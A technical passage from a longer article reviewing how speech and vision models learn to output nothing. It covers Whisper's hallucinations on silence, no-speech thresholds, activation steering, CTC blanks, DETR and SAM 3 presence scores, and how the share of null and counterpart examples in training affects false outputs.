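WebRTC left more than eight times as many errors as Silero, so the choice of detector matters. The blocklist also did well for a method that needs no audio. Barański and colleagues found no remaining hallucinations after applying it, but this was almost guaranteed, because their detection method checks for the same repetitions and phrases that the software has just deleted. The word error rate of 17.1% is better evidence, and it suggests that a lot of invented text was not on the list.

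A blocklist also depends heavily on how much audio its makers have collected. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala built one with 11 phrases from a small set of environmental sounds. On new clips from the same collection, ESC-50, it reduced the rate of false outputs from 44.25% to 38.75%. On UrbanSound8K, a collection of city noises, the rate fell only from 76.08% to 75.41%. Even a complete list of phrases would sometimes remove real speech, because people do say "thanks for watching" at the end of videos.

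### Adjusting the no-speech threshold

Lowering Whisper's no-speech threshold makes the software discard more text. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala found that this did little for large-v3: lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.5 reduced the rate of false outputs from 76.08% to 72.55% on UrbanSound8K, and only from 44.25% to 44.00% on ESC-50. The change discarded almost no real speech, so they may have been able to lower the threshold further, but they did not test this model below 0.5.

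Lowering the threshold worked much better on the medium-sized Whisper. Going from 0.6 to 0.4 cut the average rate of false outputs from 29.49% to 13.08%, while the share of speech clips wrongly rejected rose from 0.14% to 0.80%. Developers should therefore test the threshold on the model they use.

### Changing the decoder's activations

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala try to make the no-speech probability more accurate by changing the decoder's *activations*, the numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next.

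The researchers first ran Whisper on 1,200 clips without speech and saved its activations for the clips where it wrote text and the clips it correctly left blank. They paired clips from the two groups and subtracted one clip's activations from the other's in each pair. They then used singular value decomposition to find the few directions that accounted for most of the differences, and they treat these directions as a "hallucination" subspace.

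When Whisper transcribes a new clip, the software removes the part of each activation vector *h* that lies in this subspace:

*h*′ = *h* − *α*(*hB*ᵀ)*B*

The rows of *B* are the directions to remove, and *α* controls how much to remove. With *α* = 1, the component disappears, so if *h* is (3, 4) and the only direction in *B* is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). For large-v3, the researchers removed four directions at a single layer near the end of the decoder, without changing the weights.

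One version of the method applies the projection to every clip. The other, called gated projection, first runs Whisper normally and applies the projection only if the no-speech probability is at least 0.05. It then decodes the clip again and discards the text if the new probability exceeds 0.6.

The following results are for large-v3. The speech comes from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings with an easier test set called "clean" and a harder one called "other".

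| | Original Whisper | Gated projection | Projection on every clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False outputs, ESC-50** | 44.25% | 8.38% | 1.50% |
| **False outputs, UrbanSound8K** | 76.08% | 2.74% | 0.87% |
| **Speech rejected, clean** | 0.04% | 2.86% | 10.50% |
| **Speech rejected, other** | 0.00% | 1.40% | 11.47% |
| **Word error rate, clean** | 4.06% | 6.17% | 12.95% |

The projection also works well on city noises that weren't used to choose the directions, so its effect isn't limited to the kinds of sounds in the first dataset. But it makes Whisper output nothing for some real speech. Suppose a recording has 1,000 windows, 100 of them without speech, and the error rates from UrbanSound8K and clean LibriSpeech apply. The original Whisper would write false text in about 76 windows and miss almost no speech. Gated projection would leave about 3 false outputs but wrongly blank about 26 windows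 of speech. Using the projection on every clip would remove two more false outputs but blank about 95 windows of speech.

More real speech can be wrongly rejected with other models. With the medium-sized Whisper, even gated projection rejected 9.97% of the clips in the harder LibriSpeech set. The researchers suggest keeping rejected segments and flagging them for a person or another program to check, which would make such mistakes less serious.

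For a third dataset, FSD50K, the paper gives the same starting rate, 21.35%, for the small and large-v3 models. For large-v3, it also reports a higher rate, 21.43%, with the threshold at 0.5, although a lower threshold should never let more text through. The 21.35% for large-v3 is therefore probably a mistake, and it affects the paper's headline average for original Whisper.

A voice activity detector still looks like the better first choice. In the same study, WhisperX, which adds one to Whisper, averaged 5.24% false outputs across the three datasets, compared with 4.09% for gated projection (neither average includes the doubtful figure). But WhisperX rejected none of the LibriSpeech speech, and its word error rate on the clean set was 2.67%, lower than original Whisper's. LibriSpeech consists of audiobook recordings, whose readers speak clearly and with little background noise, so the test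 does not show how often the detector would cut out a quiet speaker or someone with aphasia.

Aparin and colleagues changed the encoder's activations instead. They found that a simple classifier could predict from these activations which non-speech clips would make Whisper write text. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They weakened the features that predicted false text and strengthened those that predicted no text. This reduced false outputs from 86.88% to 27.33% for large-v3 and from 72.63% to 14.11% for the small model. These rates cannot be compared directly with those for the decoder projection, because the test clips and the rule for counting false outputs were different.

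### Models that answer questions about audio

Newer systems often combine an audio encoder with a general language model, so users can ask questions about a recording as well as request a transcript. *HalluAudio* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such models detect that nobody is speaking. The benchmark includes 192 questions about what the speaker says in a recording without intelligible speech.

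Of the 11 models they tested on this, ten gave an acceptable answer less than 9% of the time.

| Model | Correct when nobody speaks |
|---|---|
| Llama-Omni2 | 99.93% |
| Kimi-Audio | 8.40% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 6.04% |
| MiMo-Audio | 2.62% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 2.14% |
| Qwen-Audio | 1.86% |
| Step-Audio-2 | 1.56% |
| Llama-Omni | 0.11% |
| Qwen2-Audio, Phi-4-Multimodal, Pengi | 0.00% |

The test is harder than plain transcription because the question "What does the speaker say?" implies that there is a speaker. A model may therefore invent speech even if its encoder detected only noise. Still, some of the invented answers look familiar. For one recording of white noise, MiMo-Audio answered "Thank you for watching!" and Phi-4-Multimodal produced a request to subscribe for more videos, while GPT-4o-Audio produced a statement about a crisis in higher education. The first two answers could come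 from video captions or from training transcripts that Whisper wrote, but the answers alone don't show which.

Llama-Omni2's near-perfect score is probably misleading. Its answer to the same recording was an apology for having no access to the audio, which is abstention rather than a finding that nobody spoke. It also scored only 12.94% on related questions that asked what a man or woman said when the recording had no such speaker. A model that often outputs this kind of apology can score well on silent clips without detecting silence.

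Gemini-2.5-Flash invented speech in nearly all the recordings that had none, yet it often refused to answer questions whose answers were in the recordings. When Zhao and colleagues asked whether two speakers' voices overlapped, it replied that, as an AI, it had no access to external audio files. So a general tendency to refuse did not stop it from inventing speech.

The newest models in this benchmark date from 2025, so the scores may not hold for the audio models released in 2026. Developers who switch to a newer transcription model may also lose a useful signal, the probability that a segment contains no speech. OpenAI's *Create transcription* documentation shows this field in an example response from the hosted Whisper, but not in the examples for the newer gpt-4o-transcribe. Developers can request the log-probability of each token instead, but that measures confidence in the text, and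 Whisper can assign a high probability to a sentence that nobody said.

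## In what form should a model express "nothing"?

The end token is the cheapest way to write a null output into a training target, but it has two meanings, "finished" and "nothing to give", and Shi and colleagues traced many empty translations to this overlap. Whisper's no-speech token keeps the two meanings apart, although the decoding software never writes it. Developers have at least six forms to choose from:

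| Form | Target for a null example | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| End token alone | The end token in first position | Transcripts |
| Dedicated token | A "blank" or "silence" symbol | Speech, live video |
| "None" class | One more label beside the real ones | Classification, object detection |
| Separate yes-or-no output | "No", with no target for the content | Finding objects in images |
| Explicit sentence or null field | "No speech detected", or a field left null | Chatbots, forms |
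| No-op or finish action | "Do nothing" or "finish" | Agents |

### Separating the decision from the content

The probability of any non-empty output *y* is the product of two factors:

*P*(*y* | *x*) = *P*(something | *x*) × *P*(*y* | *x*, something)

The probability of the null output is 1 − *P*(something | *x*) for every model. In a model that has only an end token, *P*(something | *x*) is one minus the end token's probability at the first step. Models differ in whether the network has a separate output for *P*(something | *x*).

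With a separate output, the loss splits in two. An ordinary example contributes −log *P*(something | *x*) − log *P*(*y* | *x*, something), while a null example contributes only −log(1 − *P*(something | *x*)). Null examples then train the yes-or-no decision and leave the content scores alone, though they may still change layers that both outputs share. In a shared vocabulary the two are tied together, because

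log [*P*(something | *x*) / *P*(nothing | *x*)] = log(sum of exp(*z*) over all words) − *z*(end)

where *z* is a token's score. Anything that raises the word scores also makes silence less likely.

A separate output also makes it easier to set a threshold. For the silent clip whose end token had a probability of 0.30, greedy decoding returned nothing only because the other 70% was divided among many words. How that 70% is divided is unrelated to whether anyone spoke, and it doesn't affect a threshold on *P*(something | *x*). Developers can calculate the same probability from a shared vocabulary, so they don't need a separate output just to set a threshold.

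Calibration is a stronger reason to have a separate score for whether an input needs an output. The score is calibrated if about 70% of the inputs that receive 0.7 do need one. If the scores run too high, a developer can correct them using examples labeled only "something" or "nothing", without changing what the model writes.

### A blank for every audio frame

Speech recognition had a symbol for "nothing" long before Whisper. Graves, Fernández and colleagues introduced it in 2006 in *Connectionist Temporal Classification* (CTC). A recording has many more frames than speech sounds, and usually nobody has marked which frames belong to which sound. At each frame, a CTC network therefore chooses among the possible labels and a *blank*, which means no label. The network in the original experiment had 62 outputs, 61 for speech sounds and one for the blank.

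To get the transcript, software merges consecutive repeats and then deletes the blanks. If "–" is the blank, both "a–ab–" and "–aa––abb" become "aab". Training raises the total probability of all the frame sequences that reduce to the correct transcript.

Only the sequence with a blank in every frame reduces to an empty transcript, and its probability is the product of the blank's probabilities across the frames. Ordinary speech also trains the blank, because a trained CTC network tends to produce short spikes for sounds with blanks between them. The network can therefore learn to output nothing for a frame even if no training recording is silent. It also does not feed its outputs back into itself, so it cannot build a sentence from a stray label, as Whisper's decoder can. Both differences suggest that CTC should invent less text than Whisper. Calm-Whisper has compared Whisper with a CTC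 model.

A long silence still gives the network many chances to make a mistake. If the blank has a probability of 0.99 in each of 100 frames, the empty transcript has a probability of only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Choosing the most likely label in each frame will still return nothing in this case, but it will produce text if another label is more likely than the blank in even one frame.

The blank can also become too dominant. *Why does CTC result in peaky behavior?* (2021) traces the spikes partly to the dominance of one label, such as blank or silence, and adds a correction for how common each label is. According to *Analyzing the Importance of Blank for CTC-Based Knowledge Distillation* (2025), the blank's large share of the probability does not hurt recognition but can cause problems when developers train a smaller model to imitate a larger one.

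A later design, the Hybrid Autoregressive Transducer, gives the blank its own output. As *Chunkwise Aligners for Streaming Speech Recognition* (2026) describes it, one part of the network computes a blank probability *b*, another computes label probabilities that sum to one, and the model multiplies each label probability by 1 − *b*. If *b* is 0.9 and a label has a probability of 0.6 among the labels, its final probability is 0.06. This applies the factorization above at every step. *Modular Hybrid Autoregressive Transducer* (2022) uses the separation to adapt the label part to new text without affecting the blank, which is useful because text without audio contains no evidence about when to output nothing.

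### Silence in live video

Programs that comment on live video have to decide every second or every frame whether to speak, and for most of a video they should output nothing. *Don't Pause* (2026) lists three approaches: a binary classifier, an end token that stands for silence, and a check against earlier output to find the best time to respond.

VideoLLM-online introduced the end-token approach, and *MoTE* (2026) uses it with a separate loss term, −*w* log *p*(end), for frames that no response should follow. The weight *w* controls how much silence counts relative to words, and the reported runs set it to 1. *ALIVE* (2026) instead trains its model to produce a control token for either "respond" or "remain silent". *Beyond Answering* (2026) describes a system that can also delegate the task. According to *IPIBench* (2026), MMDuet2 has a "no reply" action. This is a no-op, since the model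 will choose an action again when more video arrives, whereas a finish action would end the task.

*Proact-VL* (2026) replaces the silence token with a *response head*, a small output layer that scores whether to speak in the current second. One reason is that the chance of generating a silence token varies with decoding settings such as temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. Software can avoid this problem by reading the token's probability before applying those settings, instead of sampling the token.

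The other reason is class imbalance. If a commentator should speak once every 20 seconds and the model decides every second, 19 of every 20 targets are silence. According to the paper, this can make training unstable and cause the model to collapse into degenerate output. A response head has just as many "no" targets, but they do not compete directly with the words.

### A "none" class beside the real classes

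A classifier can treat "none of these" as one more label, just as some question-answering models can select an empty span of text. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (2019) compares three ways to handle user queries that fit none of 150 known intents. One adds a 151st class, another sets a threshold on the classifier's confidence, and the third uses a yes-or-no classifier to decide whether a query fits any intent before classifying it. The extra class and the yes-or-no classifier need a carefully chosen set of queries that fit no intent, while a confidence threshold works with any model that produces a probability. *DROID* (2025) combines an extra class with a threshold and creates some of its "none" examples by mixing the numerical representations of different intents.

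Object detectors need a "none" class even for images full of objects. DETR, which Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020) presented in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*, fills a fixed set of 100 slots, each with a class and a box, but the average training image contains only seven objects. The researchers pad the list of real objects to 100 entries with "no object", then find the best one-to-one matching between slots and entries. The loss covers both class and box for slots matched to an object, but only class for slots matched to "no object".

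An average image has 93 empty slots and seven full ones, so "no object" would dominate the class loss at full weight. Carion and colleagues divide its weight by ten, which makes the 93 empty slots count as much as 9.3 full ones, close to the actual seven.

The reduced weight distorts the probabilities. Suppose a slot has a 90% chance of being empty, given what the network can detect. If *p* is the probability it assigns to "no object", the expected loss is

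−0.1 × 0.9 log *p* − 0.1 log(1 − *p*)

The expected loss is lowest when *p*/(1 − *p*) = 0.09/0.1, so *p* is about 0.47. The network therefore learns to give "nothing" a probability of 47% when the accurate figure is 90%. A developer who treats 47% as the true probability will get too many false outputs.

During testing, the researchers also replaced each "no object" prediction with the next most likely class. This raised DETR's average precision by two points compared with leaving those slots out. Average precision ranks boxes by confidence, so a false box near the bottom of the ranking lowers the score only slightly, while an extra correct one can raise it.

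### SAM 3's presence output

SAM 3, a model from Meta, outlines every object in an image that matches a short phrase, such as "striped cat". It also has candidate slots, but Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) explain in *SAM 3* that judging each slot alone is difficult, because whether a cat is present may depend on the whole image. They add a *presence* output that all the slots share:

*P*(slot matches phrase) = *P*(slot matches phrase | phrase is present) × *P*(phrase is present)

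The presence output has its own loss and is trained on every example, while the slots' match scores are trained only when the phrase matches something in the image. Training the match scores on absent phrases as well lowered the overall score from 54.0 to 52.2. Directly training the product of presence and match score raised the overall score slightly, from 54.0 to 54.9, but made the two parts harder to use separately. With separate training, a user who knows that an image contains cats and only wants to count them can set presence to 1.

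The training data included many phrases that match nothing. In the main human-checked dataset, 88.5% of the pairs of image and phrase were null examples. Some were *hard negatives*, absent phrases for which an earlier version of SAM 3 had drawn outlines. The researchers tested the presence output and the hard negatives in separate experiments, so the scores are comparable only within each pair of rows:

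| | Overall score | Detecting presence (−1 to 1) | Locating objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without presence output | 50.7 | 0.77 | 65.4 |
| With presence output | 52.2 | 0.82 | 63.4 |
| No hard negatives | 28.3 | 0.44 | 62.4 |
| 30 hard negatives per image | 43.0 | 0.68 | 62.8 |

The presence output helped a little overall, although it made the model slightly worse at locating objects. Hard negatives helped much more, so a separate output is no substitute for good null examples. A separate output does let developers replace one part of the model without the other. When the researchers took the presence score from another model they had trained to check annotations, the overall score rose from 54.0 to 61.2, and they didn't have to retrain SAM 3.

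### When the two parts disagree

SAM 3 keeps a detection if the presence score multiplied by the detection's match score is at least 0.5. If the presence score is 0.4, even a detection with a perfect match score of 1 is rejected. A detection is also rejected if both scores are 0.7, because their product is 0.49, even though each score is above 0.5.

*SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (Wu, Liu and Zhen, 2026) shows how often a low presence score hides objects that the rest of the network has found. On images with camouflaged objects, SAM 3 returned a detection for the phrase "camouflaged object" only 2% of the time. The overlap between its output and the correct regions was 0.010, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Setting the presence score to 1 alone raised the overlap to 0.469.

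The wording of the request can have the same effect. On photographs of transparent objects, SAM 3 accepted "glass" for 93% of the images and "see-through object" for 1%. A second part of the network, which marks matching pixels directly, located the regions almost equally well with either phrase.

Removing the presence decision causes the opposite error, as these averages over several tasks show:

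| Model | Returns something when the phrase is present | Returns nothing when it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 35.9% | 99.6% |
| SAM 3 with presence set to 1 | 90.5% | 22.4% |
| SAM 3 after light fine-tuning | 98.2% | 89.2% |
| UNVEIL, without its presence decision | 100.0% | 9.9% |
| UNVEIL, with its presence decision | 98.8% | 84.7% |

UNVEIL is Wu and colleagues' adaptation of SAM 3. It learns to judge whether a concept is present partly from images that people have verified to lack it, and its training prevents the presence loss from changing the features that locate objects. Without this restriction, scores fell on 8 of 15 test sets. But the original SAM 3 made the presence decision about as well as UNVEIL after Wu and colleagues fine-tuned it on their data, so the original model's problem seems to come mostly from the phrases it had trained on. For ordinary object names, its median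 acceptance rate before this fine-tuning was 99%.

### Tagging words to keep

A model that corrects grammar by rewriting has to reproduce every word of a correct sentence to leave it unchanged. *GECToR* (Omelianchuk, Atrasevych and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that gives each word a tag instead. Its 5,000 tags include "keep", "delete", 1,167 that add a particular word and 3,802 that substitute one. In "A ten years old boy go school", the tag for "A" is "keep" and the tag for "go" changes it to "goes". The model then tags the new sentence again, since some corrections depend on others. If every tag is "keep", the sentence stays as it is, so the model needs no separate output for "no correction". Sentences with errors also teach the model when to use "keep", because many of their words are correct.

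As with CTC's blanks, small chances of error accumulate over a sequence. If GECToR kept each correct word with a probability of 0.98, independently of the others, it would leave a correct 20-word sentence alone only 67% of the time. But GECToR has a separate output for detecting errors. *Type-Driven Multi-Turn Corrections for Grammatical Error Correction* (2022) describes the training loss as the sum of a detection loss and a correction loss.

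Omelianchuk and colleagues used both outputs to make the finished model more cautious. They added a constant to the probability of "keep" and set a minimum error probability for the whole sentence. On one test set, the share of the model's edits that were correct rose from 66.7% to 77.5%, while the share of needed edits that it made fell from 49.9% to 40.2%. The researchers preferred this balance, and their main score gives more weight to avoiding wrong edits.

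They also trained in stages, first on sentences with errors and then on a smaller, high-quality set that included correct sentences. The last stage raised one measure from 64.4% to 66.7% and the other from 46.3% to 49.9%. This fits the idea that null examples help, but the last stage also changed the data quality and added training.

### Silent or explicit

An empty string is easy for software to use because it adds no stray words to a transcript and no edits to a file. But an empty string alone doesn't show whether the model found nothing or crashed. In live video, a silent model looks the same as a broken connection. Proact-VL's software avoids this by writing a fixed placeholder ("...") whenever the response head selects silence.

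A sentence such as "No speech detected" is more informative than an empty output, but it can be mistaken for transcribed speech, because someone in a recording might say those words. Varied wordings in the training data would also split the model's probability among them, as varied captions do. One fixed code in a separate field avoids both problems. For example, a speech recognizer could return an empty transcript, the status "no speech found" and a speech probability of 0.02. A developer could then log these results and have a person listen to a sample of the clips.

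An explicit statement may still be a learned habit, as Llama-Omni2's apologies about missing audio probably were. A model trained on thousands of identical "No speech detected" targets could output that sentence for a quiet speaker or an unfamiliar accent. A separate score can also be wrong. Someone reading a log would take SAM 3's low presence score for "see-through object" as a clear finding that the image contained none, unless somebody had also tried "glass".

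## How many empty examples should a model see, and which ones?

To learn when to output nothing, a model needs null examples, which are training examples whose correct output is nothing. A speech recognizer trained on too few transcribes words that nobody said, but too many can make it start omitting real speech. Developers can adjust the *null share*, the fraction of training examples that are null. They can also add *counterpart examples*, which resemble null examples but have a non-empty correct output. If a recognizer tends to write "thanks for watching" when nobody is speaking, a recording of someone actually saying it is a useful counterpart.

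### Fine-tuning Whisper on noise alone

The simplest approach is to train only on null examples. Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025), in *Calm-Whisper*, tried this with Whisper large-v3. They first ran the original model on UrbanSound8K, whose 8,732 city noises last up to four seconds each, and counted any text at all as a false output. The rate was 99.97%, and for more than half of the clips the text was "so". (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala got 76.08% on the same collection, probably because their settings or counting rule differed.)

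Conformer-CTC-Large, a CTC model, produced text for only 13.52% of the clips, as its design would suggest. But the two models also had different training data, so the gap does not measure the effect of the design alone.

Wang and colleagues then looked for the parts of Whisper's decoder responsible for the false outputs. Each decoder layer has 20 *attention heads*, which calculate how much each earlier token should influence the current one. They switched off one head position at a time across all layers and ran the clips again. Switching off any of eight heads reduced false outputs, and switching off head 1 alone cut the rate by more than 30%. Switching off any of the other 12 raised the rate, but by three clips at most, because it started at 99.97%.

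Switching off heads 1, 6 and 11 together removed about three quarters of the false outputs but made Whisper worse at transcribing speech. The researchers therefore switched all the heads back on and retrained just those three. They used 105 hours of noise and music with an empty transcript for every clip, a null share of 100%. For comparison, they also retrained the whole decoder on the same data. In the table, an epoch is one pass through the data, and the word error rates are for LibriSpeech.

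| Version of large-v3 | False outputs | Word error rate, clean | Word error rate, other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.97% | 2.12% | 4.07% |
| Heads 1, 6 and 11 off | 24.10% | 3.57% | 5.98% |
| Heads 0, 1, 6 and 11 off | 28.91% | 15.87% | 21.39% |
| Whole decoder retrained, 3 epochs | 0.01% | 100% | 100% |
| Three heads retrained, 3 epochs | 69.79% | 2.16% | 4.08% |
| Three heads retrained, 5 epochs | 15.51% | 2.19% | 4.13% |

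A recognizer that returns an empty transcript for every recording has a word error rate of exactly 100%, because every word is missing. The retrained decoder had probably learned to do this. Nothing in its training data penalized empty transcripts, so always choosing the end token gave the lowest loss.

The three-head version was trained on the same data, but training could change far fewer weights, which preserved most of Whisper's ability to transcribe. The word error rate still rose as training continued, slowly at first and then more steeply, and the researchers found the best balance at five to six epochs. They chose the heads and the number of epochs using the table's test sets, so the results may be slightly overstated.

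### A quiet model that misses real speech

Zolkepli's benchmark can show whether a retrained model still transcribes "thanks for watching" when somebody says it, which tests on noise and audiobooks can't. It has 6,267 synthetic recordings of phrases that Whisper often invents, read aloud in 83 languages, plus 11,852 other clips in eight groups, three of which contain no speech.

Zolkepli compared three OpenAI models with two versions that the company Mesolitica had fine-tuned for Malay, using training data that included non-speech audio. The last column of the table gives the *character error rate* for the typical language among 58. This rate works like word error rate but counts characters.

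| Model | Wrote words over non-speech sounds | Recovered spoken phrases | Word error rate, LibriSpeech clean | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| large-v2 | 98.8% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 0.097 |
| large-v3 | 89.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% | 0.075 |
| turbo | 80.7% | 68.0% | 3.5% | 0.078 |
| malaysian-v2 | 76.0% | 31.3% | 3.5% | 1.051 |
| malaysian-turbo-v3 | 9.3% | 41.1% | 10.6% | 1.259 |

Malaysian-turbo-v3 was by far the quietest, but it recovered only 41.1% of the spoken phrases, compared with 68.0% for turbo, the model Mesolitica started from. It also returned nothing for 58.0% of the clips in which a speaker repeats something. Zolkepli concludes that it learned a general tendency not to write instead of learning to detect silence.

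The comparison only weakly supports that conclusion. Malaysian-v2 recovered even fewer phrases, yet it still produced text for most non-speech clips, so a tendency to output nothing can't be the only reason for missed phrases. Both Malay models had become almost useless in most other languages, and the test phrases come from 83 languages. A better test would compare models that differ only in their training examples.

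### Recordings of the phrases Whisper invents

Zolkepli ran such a test with 33 pairs of fine-tuned models. To make counterpart examples, Zolkepli merged four public lists of phrases that Whisper had hallucinated, including one from NVIDIA's filter for the Granary corpus. The merged list had 40,891 phrases. Most had appeared only once and were fragments, so Zolkepli kept the 3,882 that had appeared at least twice and used speech synthesizers to read them aloud. Zolkepli then kept only the clips from which a recognizer could recover the phrase, which left 22,845 for training.

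Every model started from large-v3. Thirty of the pairs used LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, and three retrained all the weights. Within each pair, the only difference was the training data:

| | Without counterparts | With counterparts |
|---|---|---|
| Null examples | 27,868 | 27,868 |
| Other speech, including repetitions | 8,315 | 8,315 |
| Synthetic recordings of invented phrases | 0 | 22,845 |
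| **Null share** | **77%** | **47%** |

For a null example, the target was the end token straight after the language marker, which Whisper's software supplies even for silent clips.

The main test of false outputs used 4,421 real recordings in which a voice activity detector found no speech. With the counterparts, the model wrote words for fewer of these recordings in 31 of the 33 pairs, and the median improvement was 11.8 percentage points. It also recovered more spoken phrases in 32 pairs, by a median of 18.6 points. English accuracy on LibriSpeech barely changed.

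The model that Zolkepli considers the best comes from one of the two pairs where the counterparts did *not* reduce false outputs:

| | Original large-v3 | Without counterparts | With counterparts (best model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote words over speech-free recordings | 99.9% | 15.0% | 47.8% |
| Recovered spoken phrases | 69.8% | 51.1% | 82.7% |
| Word error rate, LibriSpeech clean | 3.5% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
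| Average character error rate, 58 languages | 0.305 | 0.680 | 0.398 |

Its twin produced text much less often, but it missed almost half of the spoken phrases. The best model also produced text for only one of 42 clips of room noise, compared with 26 for the original. It is clearly the better of the two for most uses, though it still produced text for nearly half of the speech-free recordings.

A voice activity detector would have left all of those recordings blank, since Zolkepli used one to select them, so the sweep gives no reason to replace a detector with retraining. Detectors still make mistakes. Wang and colleagues report that a recent version of Silero classified only 61% of the clips in ESC-50 correctly. Retraining is more useful as a second layer of protection, or where the serving software has neither a detector nor a no-speech threshold.

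All 66 fine-tuned models did worse than the original across the 58 languages. Counterparts lowered the median character error rate from 0.607 to 0.460, but did not bring it down to the original's level. Testing only in English would not have revealed this, because English accuracy held up in almost every model.

The evidence has other limits. The phrase test uses the same kind of synthetic speech as the training clips, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the synthesizers. The training data has almost no Chinese or Tamil speech and no telephone audio. All 33 pairs share one set of counterparts and one random seed, so they aren't 33 independent tests. The benchmark has 1,200 clips of speech mixed with noise, but the paper doesn't list each fine-tuned model's results on them. This gap is significant because the counterparts are clean recordings and most of the null examples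 are noisy. A model could do well on both by learning to produce text for clean audio and nothing for noisy audio.

Work on refusals supports the general idea. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) reports that, as refusal examples increased, adding borderline questions that deserve an answer limited the spread of refusals to other kinds of question. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) varied the ratio of toxic prompts to harmless prompts that only seem toxic, and got the best results with two to three toxic prompts for each harmless one.

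### Separating the phrases from the null share

Adding the counterparts also lowered the share of null examples from 77% to 47%. Zolkepli says this drop is part of how the counterparts work, but because of it, we can't tell whether the phrases themselves matter.

To see what the null share does alone, suppose that a certain hum is three times as common in clips with speech as in clips without it. For a model whose probabilities match its training data,

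odds of nothing = (null share ÷ (1 − null share)) × (how common the hum is without speech ÷ how common it is with speech)

With a null share of 77%, the odds that the correct output is nothing are 3.35 × 1/3, or about 1.12, which is a probability of 53%. With a null share of 47%, the odds are 0.89 × 1/3, or about 0.30, which is a probability of 23%. So the model with the 77% share should return nothing for the hum, and the model with the 47% share should write something.

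Lowering the null share should therefore make a model write more often. In 31 of the 33 pairs, the model trained with the counterparts wrote less often over speech-free recordings, so the null share probably doesn't explain that improvement. The number of null examples probably doesn't either, because it fell when the counterparts were added. Of the 16,000 clips in each run, about 12,300 were null without the counterparts and about 7,600 with them. A lower null share could, however, explain the better recovery of spoken phrases, even if the phrases themselves didn't help.

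Two more training sets would separate the effect of the counterpart phrases from the effect of the null share. One would replace the 22,845 counterparts with ordinary sentences in the same languages and synthetic voices, keeping the null share at 47%. If the models did just as well, the particular phrases would not matter. The other would keep the counterparts but use each null example about 3.7 times as often, bringing the null share back to 77%. Comparing this set with the original counterpart set would show the effect of the null share.

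### Why a lower training loss can mean a worse model

The models without counterparts had much lower training losses. Among the LoRA runs, their median final loss was 0.322, compared with 0.621 for the models with counterparts. A developer who chose by training loss would have picked the models that missed more speech.

An empty target is cheap to predict because it is a single token and the same one every time. Suppose a model has an average loss of 0.09 on null examples and 1.09 on everything else. Its loss on the two training sets would be

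0.77 × 0.09 + 0.23 × 1.09 ≈ 0.32

0.47 × 0.09 + 0.53 × 1.09 ≈ 0.62

These almost exactly match the medians Zolkepli reports, even though the model has the same abilities in both cases. The real losses on each kind of clip may differ from the invented ones, but the calculation shows that the share of null clips could produce the whole gap by itself.

Training software often averages the loss over tokens instead of clips, which changes how much each clip counts. If 77 null clips have one target token each and 23 other clips have ten each, the null clips supply 77% of the examples but only 25% of the tokens. They still supply 77% of the first tokens, which determine whether the output is empty. Reporting the loss separately for null and other clips avoids this problem, but false outputs and false silences still need to be measured on new recordings.

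### Which weights to train

Zolkepli's experiments compared using LoRA to train only the attention heads in the decoder layers with also training the *feed-forward* part, which transforms the attention heads' result for each token separately. With counterparts in the data, training both parts led to fewer false outputs in all 15 comparisons, by a median of 13.3 points. Without counterparts, it helped in only 7 of 15.

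Zolkepli concludes that the ability to stop is in the feed-forward layers. *Calm-Whisper* is evidence against that as a general rule, because its large reduction came from retraining three attention heads. The two studies used different data and training settings, and a model trained only on null examples has an easier task than one that must also transcribe speech. Developers should probably test both options on their own data.

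### Small null shares can still supply many examples

For *CrisperWhisper*, Wagner, Thallinger and Zusag (2024) fine-tuned Whisper large-v2 with a null share of only 1%. But they trained for 6,000 steps of 256 examples each, so the model saw about 15,000 null examples. That is more than Zolkepli's models saw with a null share of 77%.

They tested the model on the AphasiaBank recordings for which Koenecke and colleagues had found invented text. It produced no harmful inventions, but it got stuck repeating itself on 10 recordings. Its accuracy on ordinary speech almost matched the original model's. The improvement may have causes other than the null examples, because the team also changed how the model splits text into tokens, trained it on overlapping voices, and did not test a version without null examples.

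*Less is More* (Puvvada, Żelasko and colleagues, 2024) describes Canary, a speech recognizer from NVIDIA. Only 300 of its 81,500 hours of transcription data, or about 0.4%, had no speech. But NVIDIA treated non-speech audio as a separate language and sampled each language in proportion to the square root of its hours. By that formula, non-speech clips made up about 3.5% of the transcription examples in the second stage of training, the only stage that included them.

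Adding non-speech audio to the training data reduced the model's output on noise and music from 95.61 to 70.75 characters per minute, compared with 114.8 for Whisper large-v3. Some of the music contains singing, so not all of this text was invented, but the reduction is still modest. NVIDIA used the method again in *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (Sekoyan, Koluguri and colleagues, 2025), adding non-speech audio to a training set of 1.7 million hours.

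The best share varies by task, so a share that worked on one task is at most a starting point for another. *FinRAG-12B* (2026) got its best results with a 22% share of banking questions that the retrieved documents don't answer, while *Magnet* (2025) favored a 15% to 17% share of requests that none of the available tools fit. *Hammer* (2024), on tool use, and *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026), on questions a model cannot answer, found the same trade-off but kept the total amount of data fixed, so each added null or abstention example replaced an ordinary one. Some of the harm may therefore come from the loss of ordinary examples.

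### Finding null examples in uncut recordings

The choice of recordings also affects how useful each null example is. Zolkepli found that Whisper's failure rate was 54.70% on uncut recordings and 0.41% on cut ones, using AudioSet and GigaSpeech, which both draw on YouTube. These failures include long repetitions and text where a detector found no speech. On a clean collection of read speech, Whisper failed on only one of 8,000 clips.

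Part of this difference is because AudioSet has far more clips without speech. Those clips also make it useful, because a developer who looks for false outputs in a collection of cut recordings will find few and may conclude that the problem is rare. The failures in uncut recordings can serve as null examples once somebody has checked that their correct transcript is empty.

### Too many pauses can freeze a robot

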